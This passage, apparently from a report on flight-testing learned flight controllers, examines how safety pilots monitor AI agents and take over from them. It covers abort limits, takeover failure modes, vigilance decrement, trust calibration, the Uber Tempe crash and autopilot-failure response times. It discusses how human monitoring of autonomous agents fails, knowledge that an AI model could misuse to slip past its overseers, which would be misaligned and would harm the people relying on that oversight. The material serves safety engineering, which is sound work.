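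The plan's remedy is weak. The monitor must report its status correctly, and the team must try to fix any error. If that fails, the crew follow a contingency plan. At 20,000 feet, a pilot in doubt could reasonably move the stick slightly to see whether the aircraft responds, but this is a poor test fifty feet from another aircraft.

### Abort limits and the calls that end a test

An abort limit requires the safety pilot to end the test rather than just allowing it, but several of the limits in Have Leash have no numerical threshold. The safety pilot should end the test if they become distracted, lose sight of the lead for too long, or suspect that they are unwell. These instructions are sensible, but they rely on pilots to judge their own condition, and a distracted pilot is often the last to notice. An engineer in the other seat, or a conductor who gets a slow answer on the radio, may be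 better placed to judge, which is one reason to let other people stop the test.

The limits also have to be in the right order. Hobbs and colleagues want the filter to work inside the monitor's limits, but they leave open how much buffer it needs to keep the monitor from repeatedly ending tests. A human pilot's abort limit needs its own buffer, because if it is too close to a safety trip, the trip will usually act before the pilot can decide.

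The calls that end a test need as much planning as the limits. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a spoken warning from the lead to the wingman can go wrong. The lead may say nothing, perhaps because the radio has failed or the lead pilot has not seen the danger. A call that is unnecessary, too long or too early can distract both pilots and block a necessary one. A call that is too short may leave the wingman's pilot unsure what to do.

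They require that everyone learns a communication protocol before take-off, that the team tests the radios, and that the people involved can recognise an unsafe situation or are in contact with someone who can. If a warning comes late, the wingman's crew keep the aircraft safe as best they can and turn to the contingency plan. Saying too much and saying too little are both dangerous, and reducing one risk can increase the other. A good compromise would be a short agreed word that means stop, with the reason given once the safety pilot has control.

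Silence on the radio can mean that all is well or that the radio has failed, so a safety pilot cannot treat it as permission to continue.

### The safety pilot as a component

Hobbs and colleagues treat the safety pilot as one of three monitors, alongside the safety filter and the envelope monitor. Only the pilot is nondeterministic, meaning that the pilot may respond differently to the same situation. This is a drawback in a monitor, but it comes with the ability to react to things that nobody programmed. Determinism also has a drawback, since a deterministic monitor with a wrong limit will be wrong every time.

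Their method, Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, starts from a diagram of who or what sends commands to what. For each command, the analysts ask whether it could be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to keep it up for too long or too short a time. They then look for causes and write requirements. These are the entries that concern takeover by the safety pilot:

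| What goes wrong | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot's command is missing | A fault keeps it from reaching the selector | Two to four redundant signal paths |
| The pilot takes over too late | Distraction, or loss of sight of the lead | End the test if either lasts too long |
| The pilot takes over too early, or needlessly | Poor knowledge of the filter's and monitor's limits | Cover those limits in the briefing before every test |
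| The pilot takes over and flies dangerously | Impairment, or loss of sight of the lead | Check own health; end early if in doubt; keep the lead in sight |
| The monitor hands over needlessly | Noisy measurements near a limit | Train the network and design the filter to stay inside the limits despite noise |
| The monitor hands over late or not at all | A fault in the monitor | Warn the pilot; default to pilot control |

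The fourth entry is more likely than it may seem. One cause, according to Hobbs and colleagues, is a controller that stays within every limit but still puts the pilot under physical strain. Wang called his Have Remy flight "extremely nauseating". A safety pilot in that state could be told to take over, have a switch that works perfectly, and still fly badly.

The first entry gives a technical fault as the only cause of a missing command. It omits the pilot who sees what the aircraft is doing but does not intervene, either because the agent has behaved well all morning or because its mistake looks like a clever manoeuvre. There is also no entry for duration, although the method requires one. A safety pilot who hands control back to the agent too soon after a scare could set off the same failure again at a lower height.

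The analysis also gives no probabilities, so it is most useful as a checklist of ways a takeover can fail. The test it covers was still being planned, and Hobbs and colleagues describe the requirements as early-stage work.

A late takeover can lead to a collision or loss of control, while an early one loses only the test point, so a pilot in doubt has reason to take over. Hobbs and colleagues also observe that a lost test point may mean another flight, with its own risk to the people on board, so needless takeovers can add some risk too.

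### When the agent is right and the pilot is wrong

Most accounts of these tests assume that the human should have the last word, but a case in Have Leash challenges this rule. Suppose the wingman is close to the lead and banks so that the safety pilot loses sight of the lead. After some seconds the safety pilot takes over, as the plan requires, even though the network is flying correctly and the filter is receiving the lead's position and keeping the two aircraft apart.

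The pilot's commands go straight to the selector and bypass the filter. If the pilot has lost sight of the lead aircraft, a takeover therefore replaces a system that had the lead aircraft's position with a person who doesn't know where it is. Hobbs and colleagues list loss of sight both as a reason for the pilot to intervene and as a reason the pilot's own commands might cause a collision, and both are correct. The solution is to agree in advance on an escape manoeuvre that leads away from the other aircraft, and to take over early, while the pilot still has a good idea of where it is.

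A small calculation shows when the rule makes sense. Let p be the chance of serious harm if the agent continues and q the chance if the pilot takes over. Let H be the cost of that harm and C the cost of a lost test point. Taking over is the better choice when

p > q + C/H

If an accident is as bad as losing 10,000 test points, and a takeover at a safe height goes badly once in 10,000 times, the pilot should take over as soon as the agent's chance of causing harm exceeds 2 in 10,000, so almost any real doubt is enough. These numbers are invented, but a well-planned test also lowers the real threshold, because the team chooses conditions in which a takeover is unlikely to go badly.

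The missile tests fit this pattern. A pilot who mistook the strange left turn for a failure and stopped it would have lost only some data, since there was no missile. In combat the same mistake could lead to the loss of the aircraft, because taking over would itself be very risky. Giving the human final authority is therefore a good rule for the test, but its success there is weak evidence that it is a good rule for the agent's intended use.

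A safety pilot can keep the authority to decide who or what flies, including the right to switch off the whole experiment, without having every stick movement obeyed. In September 2024, the pilot testing the protective software of Singletary and colleagues deliberately pulled hard on the stick, commanding far more than the 4 g limit. The software rightly ignored part of the command and held the aircraft to within a fraction of a g of the limit.

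People can also exercise control before a flight by setting limits on what the aircraft may do, so they don't have to repeat those decisions in the air. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the X-62A flew in April 2026 with safety rules that stop an autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by its users.

The rule fails when the human is unconscious. Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance* compares the missile-evasion software to the automatic ground collision avoidance that the Air Force fielded in 2014, which can save an aircraft whose pilot is short of oxygen. Have Leash has the opposite default, since a fault in the selector gives control to the safety pilot, whatever their condition. If a hard pull by the agent had just made that pilot lose consciousness, nobody would be flying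 the aircraft even though the handover had worked as designed.

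## Noticing a failure: monitoring, trust and training

A safety pilot with full authority and a working override switch still has to notice a reason to use it, and in most test points there is none. Psychologists have studied how well people watch for rare events since the Second World War, and many of their findings are discouraging.

### Why people miss failures

The vigilance decrement is the fall in the share of signals a person detects as a watch goes on. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. People in his experiment watched a simulated radar display for infrequent signals, and their accuracy fell markedly within the first 30 minutes. Researchers have reproduced the effect many times, and *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal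 Recognition in Air Traffic Control* calls it one of the most robust findings about attention.

A safety pilot often doesn't know what form a failure will take, which makes the task harder than that of Mackworth's watchers, who knew what signal to look for. But it is easier to stay attentive in a fighter that is rolling upside down than in front of a radar screen.

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines complacency as the failure to monitor an automated system adequately. Complacency usually develops after the system has built a good record. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, people who work with systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error. An agent on its first flights has no such record, so one might expect its safety pilot to stay alert.

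A monitor's attention may drift even from a system that there is good reason to watch. In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, an experiment at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, 16 volunteers supervised automation of varying reliability. The researchers expected minds to wander more when the automation was more reliable, but found no effect of reliability. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

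A person monitoring the automation can also lose situation awareness, the understanding of what is happening around the aircraft and what is likely to happen next. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* calls the result the out-of-the-loop problem, in which the person has trouble working out what went wrong and what to do about it when the automation fails.

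More capable automation can make this worse. In a simulator experiment reported in *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews* (2024), people who were not pilots crewed surveillance missions with two automated pilots. 70.3 per cent of participants correctly answered a question testing their awareness when they flew with the simpler automated pilot, which followed waypoints, but only 44.4 per cent did with the one that also avoided collisions. The aircraft suffered less damage with the more capable pilot. The presentation concludes that an automated pilot should encourage the crew to stay engaged so that they can override it when necessary.

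Experienced pilots have the same difficulty. *Thoughts in Flight* cites earlier experiments in which pilots using a lot of automation could not answer basic questions about their situation or did not know where they were. This may have been because their minds had wandered. Stephen Casner of NASA and Jonathan Schooler of the University of California, Santa Barbara, put 18 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator to investigate what pilots think about, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

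A later study, *Vigilance impossible* (Casner and Schooler, 2015), traced failures in a practical monitoring task to distraction, daydreaming and, more surprisingly, diligence. Diligence can presumably cause a miss because a pilot who checks one instrument carefully is not looking at the others. *Mission Impossible*, UC Santa Barbara's account of the research, reports that people may be inherently bad at watching computers work, and that careful selection and training are unlikely to change this.

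A second pilot does not always help. On 21 October 2009, Northwest Airlines Flight 188, with two pilots and 144 passengers, lost contact with air traffic control for about an hour and 16 minutes and flew past its destination, Minneapolis. Plane & Pilot's *Monitoring What's Going On* calls it perhaps the most dramatic failure to monitor an aeroplane. Jarvis's *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit* notes that there is very little research on the pilot who monitors while a colleague flies. That airline role is probably the closest to a safety pilot's.

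### Strange but safe, normal but dangerous

A pilot watching another human fly can compare each manoeuvre with what they would do themselves. An ordinary autopilot has a few modes, and its pilots learn how each one behaves. *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022) sorts controllers by how much they can surprise. Rule-based controllers are very predictable and produce nothing new. Deep reinforcement learning that handles the whole task has a high potential for novelty, and people can explain very little of what it does.

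This undermines a basic habit of flight testing: predicting the result of a test point, flying it, and comparing the two. Javorsek, an Air Force colonel who directed operational testing of the F-35, argues that the habit works well for an aircraft like the P-38 of the Second World War, whose separate subsystems behave predictably. In an F-35 the subsystems are interconnected, and the prediction errors do not follow a bell curve. He was describing complex aircraft in general, but an agent with millions of weights probably makes prediction harder still. Without a firm prediction, a safety pilot can recognise little beyond a breach of a written limit or something that looks wrong.

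The way an aircraft moves can lead pilots to distrust safe flying as well as to trust unsafe flying. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reviewed some 200 hours of tests in which a system made by the company Ribbit taxied, took off, cruised and landed a two-seat light aircraft. Ribbit discloses few details, so the system may not have used learning. Just after lift-off, any sudden nose-down movement raised the pilots' stress and made them distrust the system, even when the movement was safe. During take-off the pilot's hand hovered over the disengage switch.

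To measure how the aircraft responded, the team also had to rock it back and forth at increasing rates. The pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying than when the autopilot was, although they knew the autopilot had finer control. Two pilots and three engineers rated the pilots' trust afterward from cockpit video and flight data, so hindsight may have influenced the ratings. The position of the pilot's hand is better evidence of trust because the cameras recorded it at the time.

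The opposite mistake is to accept a manoeuvre because it looks normal. Suppose an agent in a mock dogfight flies a smooth descending turn, losing 250 feet a second, and the test plan's minimum altitude is 3,000 feet below. A good fighter pilot might fly the same turn, but at that rate the aircraft will reach the minimum altitude in 12 seconds. To notice the problem, the safety pilot has to compare the height remaining above the minimum with the rate of descent, rather than judge the turn itself.

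Some invented numbers show how weak a guide strangeness is. Say that one test point in 5,000 would end in harm without a takeover, that half of these dangerous test points look strange to the safety pilot, and that 5 per cent of the harmless ones do too. The chance that a strange-looking test point is dangerous is then

(0.0002 × 0.5) / (0.0002 × 0.5 + 0.9998 × 0.05) ≈ 0.002

or about 1 in 500. By the earlier example of a threshold for taking over, which was 2 in 10,000, the pilot should still end every strange-looking test point, but 499 of every 500 such takeovers would turn out to be unnecessary. At 17 test points a flight, the average in the missile-evasion tests, the pilot would see something strange about once per flight and might fly for years without seeing it lead to harm. Experience would teach the pilot to leave strange manoeuvres alone, which is the wrong lesson. Half of the dangerous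 test points would also give no such warning.

A successful automatic recovery can look like a failure at first. Bill Gray, chief test pilot of the Air Force Test Pilot School and a safety pilot on the X-62A, told The Air Current that when a safety trip disconnects the agent and steadies the aircraft, things still seem to be going badly before they slowly improve. The pilot has to "almost take a breath for a second", he said. A pilot who had never experienced this might fight a recovery that was already working.

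Engineers can make failures easier to spot by restricting how the agent flies. The X-62A team wrote safety algorithms for its agents, and the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight in its 2023 dogfights, according to a DARPA video cited in Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. If an agent keeps to those norms, the pilot can treat a departure from them as a sign of a possible failure. But restricting the agent also removes some of the novelty that makes it attractive, since an unfamiliar manoeuvre may be a better one.

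### Trust that matches reliability

Whether a pilot acts on a suspicion depends partly on how far they trust the agent. More trust is not always better, because it should match how reliable the agent is. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, uses a definition by the researchers Okamura and Yamada that compares three chances of success. Let a be the agent's actual chance of doing a task successfully, h the chance if the pilot does it by hand, and e the pilot's estimate of a. The pilot trusts the agent too much when

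e > h > a

and too little when

e < h < a

If the agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the pilot 95 per cent, a pilot who believes the agent succeeds 98 per cent of the time will leave the task to the worse performer. An estimate of 93 per cent would also be too high, but the pilot would still make the right choice. The definition therefore excludes errors that don't affect the choice of who flies.

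In a flight test of a new agent, nobody yet knows *a*. The test is often flown partly to measure it, and it may change with every new version of the software. The agent and the pilot also have to be compared on the right task. An agent may be better than its pilot at winning a dogfight and worse at staying above the minimum altitude, and only the second comparison matters to a safety pilot.

The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory (USAARL) had 17 military aviators complete four trials of a computer multitasking test with automation available. Their trust ratings were not enough to predict how much they used the automation. A safety pilot's assurance before a flight that they will take over quickly is therefore weak evidence of what they will do.

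PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes a simulation in which 13 experienced fighter pilots monitored groups of four drones in six scenarios, four of which contained an unreliable drone. The pilots were able to distinguish the unreliable drones from the reliable ones. However, errors were common, and the pilots' task was to look for them. The result shows that experts can recognise a failure they are expecting, but not how well they would do after fifty uneventful runs.

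Better displays might help. Taylor's team at the company SoarTech tried three cues in a virtual-reality fighter cockpit. One showed whether the agent classified its position as offensive or defensive, and pilots found it useful. Another estimated the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, but this was hard to compute reliably.

The third cue is the most relevant to noticing a failure. It showed the direction and strength of the agent's next manoeuvre some seconds ahead, with a spoken warning if the load would be high. Safety pilots otherwise lack this prediction, and it would let them object to a manoeuvre before the aircraft began it. The cue was not fully working when pilots evaluated the display. The agents also updated their plans several times a second, so a preview could be out of date before anyone had read it. Because the forecast depends on information from the agent, the display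 might show a harmless turn when a faulty agent is about to fly a dangerous one.

### How Air Combat Evolution measured trust

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which put the dogfighting agents on the X-62A, also studied whether pilots would let an agent fight a dogfight while they managed a wider battle. Patrick Highland, an Air Force officer who did his doctorate at the University of Iowa, told a conference that the pilot goes from hands-on fighter to "fighter manager" and trusts an algorithm with their life. Corridor Business Journal quoted him in *UI flight expert briefs DARPA on AI in aerial combat*.

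The flights took place in L-29s, two-seat jet trainers that belong to the university's Operator Performance Laboratory. Sensors in the cockpit recorded the pilot's physical responses. According to Javorsek's slides, the pilot does a mission commander's task during a partly automated dogfight, while an eye tracker on the helmet shows how the pilot divides their attention. A pilot who trusts the agent should spend more time on the task and less time looking up to check the fight.

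Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, tried this in live flight with nine evaluation pilots and nine short combat scenarios. They recorded the pilots' gaze, mission task performance and mental workload. From these data they derived three possible signs of trust: how often pilots disengaged the agent, how much they cross-checked it, and their workload. They then validated these signs against conventional questionnaires.

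The experiment showed that researchers can compute signs of trust during a real flight, whereas earlier work had mostly relied on questions asked afterwards. It did not show whether the pilots trusted the agent the right amount. Highland and colleagues left it to future work to classify their measurements as appropriate trust, overtrust or undertrust, which would require knowing how reliable the agent was in each scenario. Nine pilots is also a small sample, especially if they differ in temperament.

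*Automating Flight Control* explains that the agents generated control inputs for the L-29 and a safety pilot in the cockpit carried them out. The pilot whose trust the researchers were measuring therefore had a human flying the aircraft a few feet away. This was a sensible way to study a new agent, but it may have made the pilots more relaxed than they would be if software were flying. The safety pilot might also have smoothed out the abrupt movements that make an agent's failure noticeable.

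In a later experiment, *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) tested a system designed to calibrate pilots' attention. They again only simulated the agents' control of the aircraft while real pilots flew live combat manoeuvres. Participants performed combat tasks better, trusted the agents more and had a lower mental workload with the system than without it. Smith and Schnell do not list whether pilots noticed failures among their measures. The increased trust and better performance on the other tasks could mean that pilots were checking the agents more efficiently or that they were checking them less than they should.

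ACE continued the research in other settings. DARPA reported a simulator event in January 2023 that measured how well pilots and agents were aligned, with flights on the X-62A to follow later that year. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and the Operator Performance Laboratory partner*, describes Have Fortitude, a project in which the L-29s flew from Edwards Air Force Base for more work on trust. At Iowa, Thompson (2022), in *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, examined how workload varies with the phase of the fight, including the distance between the aircraft and their relative positions. This could matter to safety pilots too, since they may have the least attention to spare when the danger is greatest.

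These results are difficult to apply to safety pilots. ACE was working towards a pilot who can look away from the agent and do something else, whereas a safety pilot is on board to watch it. If eye tracking showed that a safety pilot rarely glanced at the fight, that would be alarming, even though the same record would be a good sign in the fighter manager.

Counting disengagements has a related problem, because a team could mistake a less attentive safety pilot for a better agent. Javorsek took the idea from self-driving cars, whose developers report miles per disengagement, and proposed hours per disengagement for aircraft. Suppose that an agent fails in 10 of every 1,000 test points and its safety pilot notices nine of those failures. If engineers halve the failures, disengagements fall from 9 to 4.5 per 1,000 test points. They fall by the same amount if the agent stays the same and the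 pilot notices only half as many failures as before. The eye-tracking data would help to tell the two cases apart, which is a good reason to record it alongside disengagements.

### How safety pilots prepare

Preparation can teach the pilot to recognise a failure, and it can try to keep the pilot watching for one. Casner and Schooler's work gives reason for pessimism mainly about sustained watching. Recognition seems more like an ordinary skill that improves with practice.

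The X-62A's safety pilots have had a lot of experience to draw on. One of them, Gray, was the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot. The school has recently rebuilt its curriculum. Tegtmeier, in *Forging the new test Leader*, calls the change one of the most significant in the school's history and says it centres on test leadership. Kohler reports that students from one class flew in the L-29s during a thirty-day visit and got used to touchscreens and helmet tracking. This experience with new cockpits did not give them practice in noticing when an agent is failing.

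After general training, a pilot needs a checkout on the particular aircraft. Gray's description of a safety trip suggests that an X-62A checkout should include several such trips at a safe height, so that the pilot learns how a normal recovery looks and feels. No public document seems to describe what the X-62A checkout contains or how often safety pilots repeat it.

Simulator rehearsal is better documented. Wang and colleagues flew every test in simulation before flying it on the aircraft. If the simulator runs the actual agent, a safety pilot can learn how that version usually turns, climbs and reacts to an opponent, which the pilot doesn't know at first. Because the software changes so often, a short rehearsal with each new version, focused on what it does differently, would be worth the time. But a simulator on the ground doesn't reproduce the load on the pilot's body, which in a real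 jet may be the first sign that an agent has done something unexpected.

The safety pilot's briefing should cover the limits of the protective systems, as the Have Leash briefings do, and also how the team expects the agent to misbehave, including what went wrong in simulation. If an agent tends to turn back hard after passing its target, for example, the pilot can prepare for that moment. But the pilot may then pay less attention to anything the briefing didn't mention.

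To test the preparation directly, an engineer could insert faults into some simulator runs without telling the pilot which ones, and count how many the pilot caught. The earlier rescue example used a 0.95 chance of success at each step. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a pilot notices at least 95 per cent of failures would take 59 catches in a row, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Showing a rate of at least 99 per cent with the same confidence would take 299. A simulator can provide 59 faults over several sessions, but a flight programme could hardly do so. The faults would also have to be rare among the runs, or the exercise would measure how well pilots find faults they expect.

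No published study appears to have compared how many failures of a learned controller safety pilots notice with and without rehearsals and inserted faults. For now, the reason for using them is the reasonable assumption that people recognise what they have seen before. Civil aviation has not solved the problem of training pilots to monitor either. According to Plane & Pilot, a NASA scientist testified that training programmes may tell pilots to be vigilant without giving them explicit techniques.

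### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its report on the crash in 2019.

The board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. The car was travelling at a little over 40 miles an hour, so it was then about 100 metres from her. The operator was looking down towards her phone, as she had done repeatedly during the trip, and looked up only about a second before the crash. She had the authority to intervene and a working steering wheel and brake, but she did not meet the first condition for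 a rescue, which was to notice the danger in time.

Any driver who saw a person walking into the car's path would have known, without special expertise, that the car had to slow down. In the dark, even an attentive operator might not have seen Herzberg as early as the sensors did, but this operator wasn't looking at the road. Better displays of what the software was about to do, or practice with its unusual behaviour, would have helped only if they had also made the operator look at the road.

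The board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. It also blamed Uber for inadequate oversight of its operators and for doing too little about their complacency. Uber had earlier put two people in each car but had since cut this to one. A second person might have seen the pedestrian and would have seen the phone.

One possible response is to use technology to check that the safety pilot is paying attention. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* describes systems in road vehicles that stop the automation when the driver is inattentive. Some of them check for hands on the steering wheel, and drivers can fool these by placing an object on it. The helmet trackers used in the trust experiments measure something closer to attention. A test team could use one to alert the control room when the safety pilot had not looked outside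 or at the main instruments for several seconds. This would detect a pilot absorbed in a tablet, but not one who was looking at the horizon while thinking about something else.

### Minutes in a jet and hours on the road

A safety pilot on an air-combat test works under better conditions than the operator in Tempe did. The ACE agents' flights on the X-62A lasted about an hour and a half, and the crews spent part of that time checking the systems, according to Popular Science's *Why DARPA put AI at the controls of a fighter jet*. If the missile-evasion flights were about as long, their 17 or so test points came roughly five minutes apart, and the agent was flying for only part of each interval. Each period of monitoring would then have been much shorter than the half hour after which Mackworth saw a marked decline.

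A short run does not by itself keep a person attentive, though. The Uber car had been driving itself for only 19 minutes when it hit Herzberg. Its operator had a familiar route, no definite event to wait for and no natural point to start afresh. A test point has a planned beginning and end, and the pilot flies the aircraft between test points. Each handover, setup and call to begin brings the pilot's attention back to the agent. The crew can also discuss a strange manoeuvre before deciding whether to fly another.

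The work is also more absorbing. The pilot feels the agent roll or pull hard, so its actions are difficult to ignore, and its mistakes could kill the pilot. Engineers follow the flight from the ground, and in a two-seat aircraft a second person on board is usually watching too. Most importantly, everyone knows that the agent is experimental. The Uber operator's car was also experimental, but hours of uneventful driving could make it seem like a finished product.

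These advantages shrink as a programme succeeds, because people may pay less attention on the hundredth flight of a well-behaved agent than on the first. Flights in which a learned controller cruises for hours, as it would in a cargo aircraft, are more like road driving from the start. In the light-aircraft tests, the pilots' trust rose slowly during the cruise, where the autopilot held its path more precisely than they could. Rotating the safety pilot, or giving them a regular check to make and call out, would make more sense on long flights than in a dogfight of a few minutes.

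A pilot may also remain suspicious of the agent but become complacent about the automatic systems that guard against it. Gray said that the X-62A's safety trips "protect the airplane very, very well", and a long record supports his confidence. But a pilot who relies on them to monitor the flight stops looking for problems they were not designed to detect, such as another aircraft approaching from the side.

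## How much time a takeover needs

A safety pilot who notices a failure can still be too late to prevent an accident. Takeover time runs from the start of the failure to the pilot's first effective control input, and it has four parts:

takeover time = recognition + decision + movement + transfer

In a takeover, the pilot recognises that something is wrong, decides whether and how to step in, and moves a hand to the switch or the stick. The system then transfers control to the pilot. In an invented example, an alert pilot might need 1 second to recognise the failure, 0.5 to decide and 0.3 to move, and the system 0.1 to transfer control, for a total of 1.9 seconds. Engineers can shorten the movement and the transfer, for instance by putting the switch on the stick. Recognition and decision times vary much more, and an inattentive pilot may take minutes to recognise a failure. A remote pilot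 also has to wait for the radio link.

A pilot who pulls on the stick while the failing controller stays engaged may have reacted without taking over, which is why the definition asks for an effective input. Even after that input, the aircraft needs time to come out of its dive or turn. A test planner therefore has to make sure that

margin when the failure starts > loss during takeover + loss during recovery

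The margin may be height, distance or load. What remains of it after the takeover is the recovery margin, the fourth of the five conditions for a rescue. The losses before the takeover and during the recovery tend to grow together. If a controller keeps pushing the nose down, a slow pilot loses more height before taking over and then has to recover from a steeper dive.

### The delays that regulators assume

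Airliner regulators have long had to decide how quickly a pilot can be expected to deal with a failed autopilot. The American guidance is the FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), which the FAA's page for *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2* (2014) lists as active. Under this guidance, the test crew inserts a failure, waits until a pilot could be expected to recognise it, then waits for the pilot's assumed reaction time before recovering the aircraft.

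The FAA calls a failure a hardover when a control goes quickly to its full displacement. It normally allows at least 1 second for recognising one, and a moving control column alone does not count as recognition, because the pilot may not be looking at it or touching it. The delay that follows depends on the phase of flight:

| Phase of flight | Delay after recognition | Total, if recognition takes 1 second |
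|---|---|---|
| Climb, cruise, descent and holding | 3 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Manoeuvring | 1 second | 2 seconds |
| Approach | 1 second | 2 seconds |
| Last part of the landing, below about 80 feet | None | 1 second |

Europe's regulator assumes the same delays, in guidance that accompanies EASA's *CS 25.1321 Arrangement and visibility*.

In a slowover, the control moves gradually away from its correct position, and recognition can take much longer. In cruise, the FAA lets the test crew assume that the altitude alert will reveal a climb or descent. But the agency warns that a sideways drift may go unnoticed for a significant time unless the aircraft has a steep-bank alert.

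The test pilot deliberately waits out the assumed delay, so these tests show whether the aircraft is still recoverable after it, but not how quickly pilots respond. The FAA's *AC 25.1329-1*, from 1965, already used delays of 3 seconds for climb, cruise and descent and 1 second for low approaches, based on the rule that at least one pilot monitors the autopilot at all times.

A safety pilot watching an agent in a mock dogfight most closely resembles the manoeuvring case, which would suggest 2 seconds. That is probably too short for many agent failures. An airliner pilot can recognise a roll failure by the excessive bank, but steep banks are normal in a dogfight, and the safety pilot may need several seconds to see that one will endanger the aircraft. The FAA cautions that novel functions may need other methods of assessment.

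### How pilots responded to unexpected failures

*Automation in General Aviation* (Beringer and Harris, 1997), a study from the FAA's medical institute in Oklahoma City, measured how private and professional pilots responded to autopilot failures they had not been told to expect. The researchers told the pilots that the study was about using autopilots in routine flying, then had them fly an instrument route of a little over an hour in a simulator set up as a Piper Malibu, a single-engine aeroplane. Each pilot met four failures, about 15 minutes apart.

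The first study had 29 pilots. The second, nine months later, had 24, some of whom had taken part in the first. The table gives times measured from the start of the failure.

| Failure | Pilots in the study | Response | Median | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast roll, 12–15 degrees a second | 24 | Disconnected the autopilot | 3.1 s | 42.8 s |
| Moderate roll, 6 degrees a second | 29 | Disconnected the autopilot | 8.5 s | 107.1 s |
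| Pitch trim running nose-up | 29 (25 usable) | Took a first action | 6.9 s | 39.2 s |
| Slow pitch-down, 0.2 degrees a second | 24 | Disconnected the autopilot | 15.4 s | 73.7 s |
| Attitude indicator drifting to a false bank | 24 | Recognised the general problem | 34.8 s | 263 s |

For the fast roll, the median was within the 4 seconds that the regulators' figures allow in cruise. But the mean was 7.3 seconds, more than twice the median, because a few pilots were very slow. About a fifth took 5 seconds or longer to disconnect. Most pilots had turned the control wheel against the roll by then, so few exceeded the 60-degree bank limit. If a planner designed a test around the median, half of the pilots would be too slow, so the slowest pilots' times are a better guide.

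Slow failures give pilots more time to take over than violent ones, but they are easier to miss and can end in a steeper bank. When the drifting attitude indicator led the autopilot to bank the aircraft gradually, pilots let the bank reach 48 degrees on average, compared with 38 degrees in the fast roll.

Much of the delay in the moderate roll seems to have come from pilots deciding what to do. Eighteen pilots disconnected the autopilot before doing anything else significant, and their median time to disconnection was 5.9 seconds. The median was 23 seconds for the ten pilots who first flew against the autopilot or steered through a mode that kept it engaged. Some pilots later said they preferred to fly through a mild failure while they diagnosed it, and Beringer and Harris note that owners may want data for the repair technician.

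More training did not necessarily prevent this. In the first study, pilots who overrode the autopilot during a slow roll failure reported nearly twice as much recent instruction and simulated instrument flying as those who disconnected at once. Many of them flew for a living. A firm rule to disconnect first and diagnose afterwards would save time that a faster switch could not.

The most dangerous failure was a nose-down runaway of the pitch trim. Trim holds the elevator in position so that the pilot does not have to keep pushing or pulling. At first the autopilot held the nose up against the runaway trim, which hid the problem. When the pilots disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft was trimmed to dive, and the trim kept running unless they held down a switch or pulled a circuit breaker. The median pilot took some action within 6.1 seconds but took 16.1 seconds to pull the breaker.

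Thirteen of the 24 pilots did not recover. The researchers stopped the simulation when the aircraft went too fast or kept descending steeply close to the ground. On one typical flight, the nose was already 18 degrees down after 6.7 seconds. Half of the pilots were given a warning tone. It made no apparent difference, but the groups were too small for a firm conclusion.

Autopilots can hide other problems in the same way. The FAA circular warns that an autopilot may mask the effects of ice on the wings, or compensate for unequal thrust so well that the pilot does not notice an engine problem. A learned controller designed to adapt to damage, like the one on NASA's F-15B, could presumably hide problems too. The aircraft would keep flying well until the controller ran out of control authority, and the pilot would then take over an aircraft that was already difficult to fly.

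It is hard to say whether safety pilots would do better than these pilots. Safety pilots should be faster because they expect the controller to misbehave, many are trained test pilots, and in a real aircraft they would feel a sudden roll, which the pilots in a fixed simulator could not. But the simulated failures were simple, while a learned controller's mistake may look like a clever manoeuvre. Four failures in about an hour may also have made the simulator pilots more alert than they would be on an ordinary flight. FAA flight-test staff told Beringer and Harris of certification tests in which nobody noticed an inserted failure until the test administrator or safety pilot pointed it out, sometimes after the aircraft had reached its limits.

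### Startle, and why rehearsals give flattering times

Startle is an involuntary reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a bang or a violent pull. The muscles tense, the eyes blink, and attention jumps to the cause. Surprise is the realisation that events do not match expectations. Startle usually passes quickly, but surprise can last longer because the pilot has to find a new explanation before choosing what to do. A startled pilot may freeze, or may grab the stick and quickly move it the wrong way, which does not count as an effective input.

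A pilot who knows that a failure is coming avoids most of this delay. If an engineer announces that the agent will roll hard within the next minute, the pilot already has an explanation, has decided to disconnect, and probably has a thumb on the switch. Recognition and decision then take little longer than a simple reaction. Such a test measures the time for movement and transfer reasonably well but greatly underestimates the total takeover time for an unexpected failure.

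Rehearsal may still make pilots somewhat faster. In Beringer and Harris's first study, pilots who had recently experienced an autopilot failure tended to respond faster to three of the four failures. In the second study, however, pilots who had been through the first did not reliably do better than newcomers. A team should not assume that the times it records in rehearsal will match those in the air.

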